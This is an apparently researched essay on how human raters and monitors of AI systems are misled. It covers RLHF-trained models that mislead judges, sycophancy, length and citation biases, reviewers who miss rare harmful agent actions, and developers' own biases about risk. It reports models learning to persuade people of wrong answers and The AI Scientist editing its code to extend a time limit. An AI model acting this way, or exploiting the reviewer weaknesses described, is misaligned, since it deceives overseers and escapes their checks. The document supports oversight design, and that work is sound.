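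The evidence that preference training raises assertiveness is weaker. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, so training on quality ratings could easily reward assertiveness. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* also compares Llama 2 13B, which was trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, with Command 52B, which was not. Llama 2 sounded more assertive at the same rated quality, but the models differ in many other ways.

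### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem by comparing the same model before and after training. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other, a model wrote a program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test it.

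The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the students' habit of writing a few simple tests.

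| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs judged correct, before and after training | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval of the models' outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs' correctness barely improved. With the first reward model, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-choice question, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

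The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. People spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so carelessness does not explain why they were misled. Imperfect rewards seem to be the cause, since models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often.

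The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. The programming result is also better evidence about weak tests than about style. But the Chatbot Arena result came from an ordinary source of preference data, and nobody had instructed the model to mislead anyone.

### Length, formatting and citations

Recent studies find that people's preference for longer answers varies widely. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that the chosen answers in its data averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of under 2%. *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers compare AI answers about scientific literature, measured the preference by adding length to the Bradley-Terry model. The length coefficient was 0.14, and a larger coefficient means that length does more to help an answer win. *SciArena* cites coefficients of 0.25 for Chatbot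 Arena and 0.33 for Search Arena, a similar site for AI systems that search the web.

Part of this apparent bias may reflect content. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena and found no significant effect of length after controlling for each answer's amount of unique content, its citations and the model that wrote it. They did find a large length effect in a second dataset of only 169 comparisons.

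Citations show more clearly what happens when people don't check. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations raised an answer's chance of winning almost as much as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). The researchers who judged answers in SciArena preferred those whose citations matched their claims. Hou and colleagues found that these researchers also slightly favoured answers with fewer citations overall but a wider range of sources. The two groups differed in expertise and asked different questions, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people relying on cues such as citations mainly when they can't or don't check them.

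Reward models can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong one. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from data used to train several public reward models. When only one of the two answers had the feature in question, raters chose the one with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time and the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one such feature. On the pairs that tested jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters more than half the time.

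### Flattery as a product of preference data

A chatbot can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it matters most when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference data will teach it. They consider a prompt that contains a false belief, with some possible answers that agree and others that correct the user. If P is the chance that raters prefer a particular agreeing answer to a particular correcting one, the bias is the average over all such pairs of

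ln(P / (1 − P))

When this average is positive and the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices well, the fitted rewards favour agreement, and mild optimisation makes the chatbot agree more often.

The average depends on how strongly raters prefer an answer as well as on which answer wins more pairs. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 10% of the time in the tenth. In log-odds, the first nine pairs add about 1.8 and the tenth subtracts 2.2, so the reward slightly favours correction. A few comparisons in which raters firmly reject a false claim can therefore outweigh many in which they mildly prefer agreement.

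Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, generating more candidate answers and keeping the one with the highest reward made the chosen answer more likely to repeat the user's mistake, and on the rest it made this less likely. The private reward models behind leading chatbots may do better, but the problem has reached deployed systems. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI blamed a lapse in a model's behaviour on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

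Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, people who rate replies to their own prompts will reward flattery more than independent raters do. Consistent with this, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that independent raters chose the flattering version of an answer only about half the time. But their test had just 100 pairs and no raters who had written the prompts, so it can't confirm the conjecture. A developer could test it cheaply by giving the same pairs to the users who wrote the prompts and to other people.

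### Who is said to have written the text

In 1936, Lorge and Curtiss found that people agreed more with a statement praising "a little rebellion" when they thought Thomas Jefferson had said it than when they thought Lenin had. In Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with a quotation credited to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. The 6,325 participants agreed more when it was credited to Washington, with a d of 0.32 (99% interval 0.25 to 0.39), or about 6 points on the 100-point scale used earlier.

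The effect was significant in the expected direction in 47% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. It varied more between sites than most effects of its size, partly because it was stronger in American samples, where Washington is presumably better liked. The strength of the bias therefore depends on what raters think of the source. Some of the bias may be reasonable, since the same words can mean something more violent when bin Laden says them.

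Experiments that label text as AI-written have found smaller and less consistent effects. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The drop was about a third as large as the drop caused by a "false" label. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policy, labeled as the work of an AI, labeled as the work of a human expert, or unlabeled. Most people believed the labels, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much the arguments changed their views.

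A source label on a rating form can affect training even if the label is not part of the reward model's input. If raters favour answers with a particular company's name on them, the reward model will learn to favour whatever style that company's answers share.

### Claims that people have seen before

Repetition can also make a claim seem true. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino reported this illusory truth effect in 1977, and other researchers have replicated it many times. The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) registered their analysis in advance and tested 567 people at delays from a few minutes to a month. Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones at every delay. The difference averaged about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and shrank with time.

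These studies used trivia statements rather than AI answers, but raters could encounter the same kind of repetition, because several answers sampled from one model often repeat the same false claim. If the effect carries over, a rater would become more lenient towards the claim with each answer. Spreading such answers across different raters would avoid this without adding any ratings.

### When style is part of the quality

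People can have good reasons to care about style, since a list can make instructions easier to follow and a longer answer may be more complete. In the pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote to test structure, the reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15% of the time, so people did tend to prefer the list. *compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing chatbots, acknowledges that a bias towards style is hard to separate from genuine preference.

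The objection is strongest for readability and weakest for confidence. A clear layout helps the reader even when the rater has checked nothing, whereas a confident tone is useful only if it matches how likely the answer is to be right. Developers should therefore decide which features they want to reward before removing any. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find out what raters currently reward, using a program that extracts recurring features from the answers without being told what to look for. In seven datasets, a small number of features that people can interpret accounted for most of the preference signal.

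### Hiding the source and checking facts

The easiest remedy is to hide the source. Developers should remove model names from rating forms and cut any sentences that reveal an answer's source. This is less suitable when people are approving an agent's actions, because the identity and past reliability of the system that proposed a command are legitimate evidence.

Asking raters to score accuracy separately does little on its own. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that raters judged answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring each quality separately improved the factual judgments of AI judges but brought no significant improvement among crowd workers, who still had to work out which claims were false.

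Raters need evidence and enough time to use it. Participants in Wen and colleagues' experiment had the passage, but three minutes is too short to read about 5,000 tokens carefully. A better form would show raters one claim beside the few sentences that should support it, and have them judge whether those sentences do.

This check should supplement overall comparisons rather than replace them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers judge legal work they had produced with AI at three intended levels of quality. Comparing two pieces recovered the intended order far better than scoring each against a detailed checklist (average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.15) and took less than half the time.

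### Correcting for length and style

Developers can match the length of the two answers in each comparison so that raters can't favor the longer one. But a reward model trained only on matched pairs doesn't learn how to score padding. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the padded, vague or flattering version loses. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred such versions fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and the models did about as well as before on a general test.

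Statistical correction leaves the answers alone and adjusts the model fitted to the votes. If sA and sB measure the length of the two answers, the chance that A wins becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + γ(sA − sB))))

where γ (gamma) is the weight that voters give to length. The program estimates γ together with the scores, so that rA and rB describe how the answers would compare at equal length. When LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, corrected for length and formatting in *Does style matter?* (2024), the ranking of models changed. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, since users may prefer the faster model.

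The correction removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding. In the earlier worked example, raters gave B an extra 0.8 for its length, and removing that bonus gives A a lead of 0.5. If B had earned 0.3 of that 0.8 through useful detail, A's true lead would be 0.2, and the correction would overstate it. Arena, which now runs the leaderboard, admits that its correction for emotional tone has the same weakness, because better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone.

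Agreement with other rankings can't show that a correction for length is right. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied such a correction to an automated test, and the test's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is encouraging, but Chatbot Arena's voters also favor longer answers.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for every extra word or word fragment. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy appeared when they trained it without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out such a swap.

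A developer who penalises length should therefore measure confidence, flattery and accuracy in the model's answers after training, as well as in the old comparisons. The measures can overlap. *BA-DPO* (2026), a method for removing biases that raters share, adjusts its measure of formatting for length, because a model that writes less will also use fewer lists and headings.

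## Missing rare failures during long review

A confident tone or a long explanation can mislead someone studying one answer. People who monitor AI agents face a different difficulty, because they have to read a great deal and almost all of it is harmless. In this kind of work, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect) and detect fewer targets the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement). Lists of cognitive biases seldom include either effect, but both tend to make people miss failures.

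### Less able to see or less willing to report

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like those airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, cite these figures and describe a similar experiment in which 20 young adults looked for tools among toys, clothes, birds, and fruit and vegetables.

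Signal detection theory offers a way to work out why people miss more. It assumes that each picture leaves an impression of how likely it is to contain a target, and that people report a target when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions left by pictures with and without a target, in standard deviations. The threshold (c) is 0 when it lies midway between those averages, and higher when people demand stronger evidence. If H is the share of targets people report and F is the share of empty pictures in which they wrongly report one, then

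d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z reverses the bell-curve function Φ used earlier. For example, z(0.84) is about 1, because 84% of the curve lies below 1.

The table shows these formulas applied to the average results of the ten people who could not change their answers. The last column shows results for the other ten, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed | False alarms | d′ | c | Missed when people could correct themselves |
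|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

People distinguished tools from other objects equally well throughout, but they became less willing to report a tool. Raising the threshold when targets are rare is partly sensible. To get as many answers right as possible, a person should set the threshold c at ln((1 − p) / p) / d′, where p is the share of pictures with a target. When p is 2%, that is about 1.0, not far below the observed 1.4. But for overseers, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. If it does 49 times as much harm, the best threshold at 2% is 0.

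Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses were slips, in which people pressed the "absent" key out of habit and noticed the tool a moment too late. About 94% of the corrections fixed a miss. The groups were small, though, and people averaged less than three seconds per picture. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation of the low-prevalence effect only for some circumstances. The explanation probably applies to approval prompts that people click through in seconds. A developer could hold each approved action for a few seconds and show a cancel button, which would be a small burden even if it caught only some of the slips.

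### How well the low-prevalence effect has replicated

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence raised the threshold by 1.80 standard deviations (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14), measured with a version of Cohen's d that corrects for small samples. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The researchers expect a new study to find a shift between 0.10 and 3.50, so the size varies widely but the direction should hold. The true average is probably below 1.80, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, which is a sign of selective publication, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

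Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. The hospital's radiologists had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than these six did in the session. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives the miss rate during normal work as up to 30%. Other differences between a special reading session and a working day may account for part of the gap. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 in which prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy.

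People may miss very rare targets even more often. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the whole difference.

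The laboratory figures may overstate the problem for AI oversight, because feedback can strengthen the effect and reviewers of AI agents seldom learn whether each approval was right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift, by about 0.97, when people learned after every item whether they had been right. With rare targets, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. In experiments on matching faces, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback. In some sorting tasks it reversed, and people began to count milder cases as members of the rare category. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found a large effect, and a long run of approvals after which nothing goes wrong may affect reviewers in the same way as explicit feedback.

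None of these experiments used agents' logs. Reading a command and working out what it will do is slower than spotting a hammer, so the experiments' miss rates are not a reliable guide to how often reviewers would miss failures in logs.

### Detection during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more signs of submarines the longer they were on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In the clock test he published in 1948, people watched a pointer that moved in regular steps and were asked to report the occasional double step. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of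 it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. It describes a 1995 meta-analysis in which See and colleagues covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell by an average effect size of 0.71 between the start and end of a session. That figure is not comparable with a Many Labs d because See and colleagues divided by a measure of variation that excludes stable differences between people, which makes the effect look larger.

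Most researchers agree that the threshold rises, but they disagree about whether sensitivity falls. If people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a higher threshold can only reduce their correct detections, so the calculated d′ falls even when sensitivity has not changed. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals and including some names of other creatures as lures. When they analysed only the targets and lures, the threshold rose but sensitivity did not fall. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never falls in any task. They also discuss lapses, periods in which people stop attending and respond to nothing. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset with a method that allowed for lapses, the lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

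Lapses in attention may also contribute to the low-prevalence effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. But inattention can't explain the whole effect. The experiments in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* kept the total number of targets constant and varied which type was common, and people still missed more of the rarer type.

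Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. As with the low-prevalence effect, the evidence comes from many separate experiments rather than one protocol repeated at dozens of sites, so the decrement's existence is much more certain than its size. However, Donald Broadbent, an early vigilance researcher, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. If so, detection should decline less when reviewers handle approval requests that wait on the screen than when they watch a live log scroll past. In some complex tasks with up to 36 sources to watch, performance hardly declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout.

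### Ten harmful actions in 10,000

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 10 of them are harmful. A reviewer who misses 7% of harmful actions lets through 0.7 on average, and one who misses 30% lets through 3. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is 52% for the first reviewer and 97% for the second.

Fewer misses mean more interruptions. At the false-alarm rates Fleck and Mitroff found for common and rare targets, the more alert reviewer would stop about 70 harmless actions and the less alert one about 6. Stopping 64 more harmless actions to catch two more harmful ones is worthwhile if the harm is a deleted database, but not if it is a misnamed file.

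The harmful actions in this example are ten times rarer than the rarest targets in the 2005 experiment, so the reviewer could miss more than 30% of them. If the reviewer missed them as often as Airport Scanner players missed the rarest items, about seven of the ten would go unnoticed.

### Approval fatigue and reliable agents

Many AI agents ask the user for permission before taking certain steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. It cites research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Its evidence on fatigue comes largely from users' own accounts, which can't show how many harmful requests people let through.

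A high approval rate can't show that a reviewer is catching harmful requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all requests, and someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves 100%.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on research tasks. They argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users grow complacent and the reliable agent's failures are harder to notice. One of their examples is The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who checked only the finished results could easily overlook this.

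The visual search experiments support the argument made by Passi and Singh, who did not measure reviewers' error rates. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold kept rising as targets became rarer, by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point. But most of their data came from prevalences of 2% to 5%, and good agents may fail much less often.

Careful review also becomes more expensive as AI systems become more reliable. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on keeping human reviewers vigilant. When errors are rare, reviewers spend nearly all their effort on outputs that turn out to be fine, so the pay needed to sustain that effort rises sharply. Suppose checking an action properly takes effort worth 50 cents, and the only reward is a bonus for each failure found. The bonus then has to be at least $50 if one action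 in 100 is a failure, and at least $500 if one in 1,000 is. Bastani and Cachon conclude that an organisation might reasonably choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged, or accept occasional failures and drop the human review.

Bonuses for accuracy had little effect in the experiments on deference described earlier. In visual search, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, but prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

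### Planting known failures

Many countries already require airports to use a system that inserts fake images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners at once when they have found one. The system is mainly used to train and monitor staff, but it might also help them catch real threats by making threats seem more common.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect. Only inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback worked, but it also increased false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this remedy again with 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls. Fifty extra trials with feedback improved detection in the real trials, whether the extra trials came in one burst or were scattered through the task. False alarms stayed below 2.2%.

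When people searched for both Ts and Os, planting more of one letter mainly helped them find that letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at items resembling the planted targets but did not inspect more items overall. If this carries over to AI oversight, a reviewer who sees many planted file deletions will get better at spotting deletions but hardly better at spotting leaked passwords. Reviewers would improve least at catching the kinds of failures nobody thought to plant.

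The planted trials were also numerous enough to raise the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. With 10 harmful actions in 10,000, a developer would have to plant 194 more for harmful actions to make up 2% of what the reviewer sees, or a total of 1,100 more for them to make up 10%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases detected no more cancers than having two people screen each image.

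Planting failures is still a useful way to measure how many failures reviewers catch. If they catch 80 of 100 planted failures, they probably catch about 80% of failures of that kind, with a margin of error of 8 points. Paying reviewers for these catches also makes checking worthwhile more often. With failures at 2%, the $500 bonus in the example above falls to $25. Developers should give feedback on the planted cases but not confirm every routine approval, since constant confirmation seems to strengthen the expectation that nothing is wrong. They must also ensure that a planted action cannot run if somebody approves it.

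### Shorter shifts and second readers

Breaks reduce the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. In another experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Much of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, so cutting a shift from four hours to two will achieve little unless the shift also includes breaks.

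Giving reviewers breaks does not make failures any less rare. Fleck and Mitroff prompted people to take a break after every 200 pictures, and those who could not correct their answers still missed 31% of the rare tools. Rotating reviewers has a further drawback with agents, because a new reviewer has to work out what the agent has been doing before they can judge its next step.

A second reader helps if the two people miss different things. If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful actions independently, both would miss only 9%, or about one of the ten harmful actions. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) found that search errors were mostly random, so people often catch on another look what they missed before. They suggest that double reading could therefore reduce errors. However, Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which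 it did not.

Some harmful actions look innocent to every reviewer. If each reviewer misses 30% of harmful actions, and a third of those misses are of this kind, two readers together miss about 14%, rather than the 9% expected if their misses were independent. Adding more readers cannot bring the figure below 10%. Double reading also doubles the reviewing time and adds false alarms, so it suits a small number of dangerous actions better than a whole log. The second reader should not see the first one's verdict.

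### Sending people only the risky cases

An automated filter can make failures less rare for the reviewer by passing on only suspicious actions. Suppose it flags 200 of the 10,000 actions, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Harmful actions now make up 4.5% of what the reviewer sees. Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest a miss rate between 19% and 31% at that prevalence. At 25%, the reviewer would catch an average of 6.75 of the 10 harmful actions, slightly fewer than the 7 caught by someone who reads everything and misses 30%, but would read only a fiftieth as much. Some of the saved time could be used to have a second reader check the flagged actions independently, which would raise the average to 8.4.

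This depends on the filter's mistakes. No person sees the tenth harmful action, and people may take the absence of a flag as proof that an action is safe. Checking 200 of the unflagged actions at random would find it only 2% of the time, though over many months such checks can show how much the filter misses. Adding known failures to the filter's input tests the filter faster. In Bastani and Cachon's analysis, the case for triage is strongest when an AI system is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look. Triage helps less with failures that nobody can predict.

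People can also do the sorting themselves. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled a target, instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect vanished. This is impractical for luggage, because every bag would yield a suspect item, but a reviewer could pick the riskiest action from each batch of 20, which would leave 500 of the 10,000 for closer inspection. However, the effect returned when Gillies and Kosovicheva asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. The closer inspection should therefore bring in new evidence, such as a trial run of the action on a copy of the data, because a reviewer who only looks at the same line again is likely to repeat the first mistake.

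## Biases in developers' own judgments of risk

A filter or a second reader can help someone review an agent's actions. The people who decide whether to keep training a model, or whether to release it, make one large decision instead, and they are often a small group who have worked on the model for months.

AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, lists five biases that could lead developers to misjudge a dangerous system: the illusion of control, scope insensitivity, escalation of commitment, the mere-exposure effect and optimism bias. Because many bias experiments had failed to replicate, Critch tried to choose biases whose experiments had replicated well. Critch wrote the list in 2018 and published it some years later.

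The evidence cited for the list comes mostly from literature reviews and meta-analyses of published studies, which are weaker evidence than studies that repeat one protocol at many sites. The Many Labs projects tested only a simple effect related to one item on the list, escalation of commitment.

### The illusion of control

People with an illusion of control think they have more influence over a chance outcome than they do. In Ellen Langer's 1975 experiments, people wanted an average of $8.67 to give up a lottery ticket they had chosen, but only $1.96 for one they had been given. In another of the experiments (described in Clark and Wohl, 2021), people learned their three lottery numbers either over several days or all at once. When offered a ticket in a lottery with better odds, 64% of the first group kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the second.

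Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to win. In the first experiment, people rated their chances at 5.49 out of 9 if they had chosen their numbers and 5.45 if a computer had. Klusowski and colleagues point out that people may keep a ticket they chose for other reasons, such as liking the symbol on it or expecting to regret giving up a winner.

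In their final experiment, a computer hid a $1 prize at random in one of three boxes, and people estimated each box's chance of containing it. The right answer is one third for every box. *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with 3,064 people. The table shows how many people gave the boxes unequal chances.

| When people gave their estimates | Klusowski and colleagues | Monson and colleagues |
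|---|---|---|
| Before anyone selected a box | 24% | 20.7% |
| After receiving a random box | 36% | 22.2% |
| After choosing a box | 19% | 22.0% |

If choice created an illusion, the bottom row would have the highest figures. Some people did hold irrational beliefs about the boxes, but they held them whether or not they got to choose. Such beliefs can look like an effect of choice because someone who thinks the middle ticket is lucky will pick it and then rate it highly, while someone with the same belief who receives a random ticket usually gets a different one.

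Researchers had already published doubts about the effect when Critch wrote the list. The blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, whose four attempts to replicate findings of this kind all failed.

These failures concern choice, and Langer also proposed other causes, including familiarity and active involvement. A related claim is that people who win early in a random series overrate their ability to predict the rest. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication with a smaller effect than expected and one with mixed results. A team whose first few safety tests went well might therefore become too sure of its predictions. People have no control over pure chance, so any error they make in judging their control has to be an overestimate. But developers have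 partial control over their models, and experiments on pure chance can't show whether they overestimate it.

### Optimism about one's own risks

Critch defines optimism bias as people's tendency to think they are less at risk than their peers, and suggests that developers may be too optimistic about their own systems compared with other people's. Researchers usually test for this bias by asking people how their chance of an event, such as getting a disease, compares with that of an average person like them. Answers run from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks should average out to the average risk, so researchers treat a negative mean as a sign of optimism.

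Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, argued that this method can find optimism where there is none. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, illustrate the problem with people who know their own future. About 6% of people in the UK get lung cancer. Suppose those 6% correctly answer +3 and the other 94% cautiously answer −1. The mean is

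0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

The result looks like optimism even though nobody is optimistic. For the answers to average zero, the 6% would have to choose a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

Small samples add to the problem because they are more likely to include too few people with a rare disease than too many. People also often overestimate how common rare diseases are, which makes the problem worse. If they think that 10% of people get lung cancer when the true rate is lower, more of them will have reassuring evidence about themselves, such as no family history, than a 10% rate would imply. Their average estimate of their own risk will then fall below 10% even without wishful thinking.

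This explanation predicts that people will look pessimistic about rare good events, since most people will not experience those either, whereas genuine optimism would make them look optimistic. Several earlier studies had found pessimism about rare good events, and Harris and colleagues found no optimism in five studies that controlled for the statistical problems. In two of those studies, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones.

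*Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* replies that researchers study four types of unrealistic optimism and that the criticism mainly concerns one, in which a group compares itself with the average. Researchers can also compare people's forecasts with what later happens to them, a method that the lung cancer calculation does not undermine. This defends the wider idea well, but Critch's list uses the comparative definition.

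FORRT's *Why it won't happen to me* records a successful replication from 2020, with an effect size of d = 0.40 for comparative risk judgments, but that result relies on the disputed comparison. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, a preregistered replication with 1,203 people, provides better evidence that people overrate themselves. Most participants placed themselves above the median for driving safety and skill, which can be true of at most half of them. However, rating one's own driving is a different task from predicting how an AI system will fail.

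If one AI developer in ten will have a serious incident next year, the other nine could be right to call their risk below average. A survey in which most developers said so would not show that they were biased.

### Money already spent

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action. One possible cause is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover influence what they do next. In Many Labs 1, Klein and colleagues asked people to imagine having a ticket to see their favourite football team on a freezing day. People said they were more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free.

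The original study found a d of 0.23, with an interval that included zero. The replication found 0.27 among 6,330 people (99% interval 0.20 to 0.34), so a random member of the group that paid gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time. The effect was significant in half of the 36 samples, was never significant in the opposite direction, and varied between samples no more than chance would produce, which is good evidence for a small bias.

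The football result is much weaker evidence about organisations than about individuals. The ticket holder decides once, alone, with no reputation at stake, whereas the head of an AI project receives uncertain evidence for months, answers to other people, and may have promised results. Critch cites a study from 2000 which reported that software teams are prone to escalation. The pressures on a project could make escalation stronger than the football result suggests, but nobody can estimate how much stronger from a question about a ticket.

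Continuing a troubled project can also be sensible. Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a model that is proving hard to make safe. Finishing it would cost $20 million, and starting again with a safer design would cost $60 million. The decision should depend on the $40 million difference in future costs and the difference in risk, not on the $100 million already spent. A proposal that lists only each option's future costs and risks makes this comparison easier.

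### Scale and familiarity

Scope insensitivity means failing to respond to the size of what is at stake, even when that size changes by a factor of ten or more. Critch cites four studies of how people value public goods, and notes that the bias could lead people to overestimate or underestimate a catastrophic risk. The studies are about intuitive valuations, which may not reliably predict how a safety team with time and data would judge a risk.

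A team can easily guard against this bias by converting risks to a common scale. Daily failure chances of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 may both sound small, but over a year they come to 3.6% and 31%.

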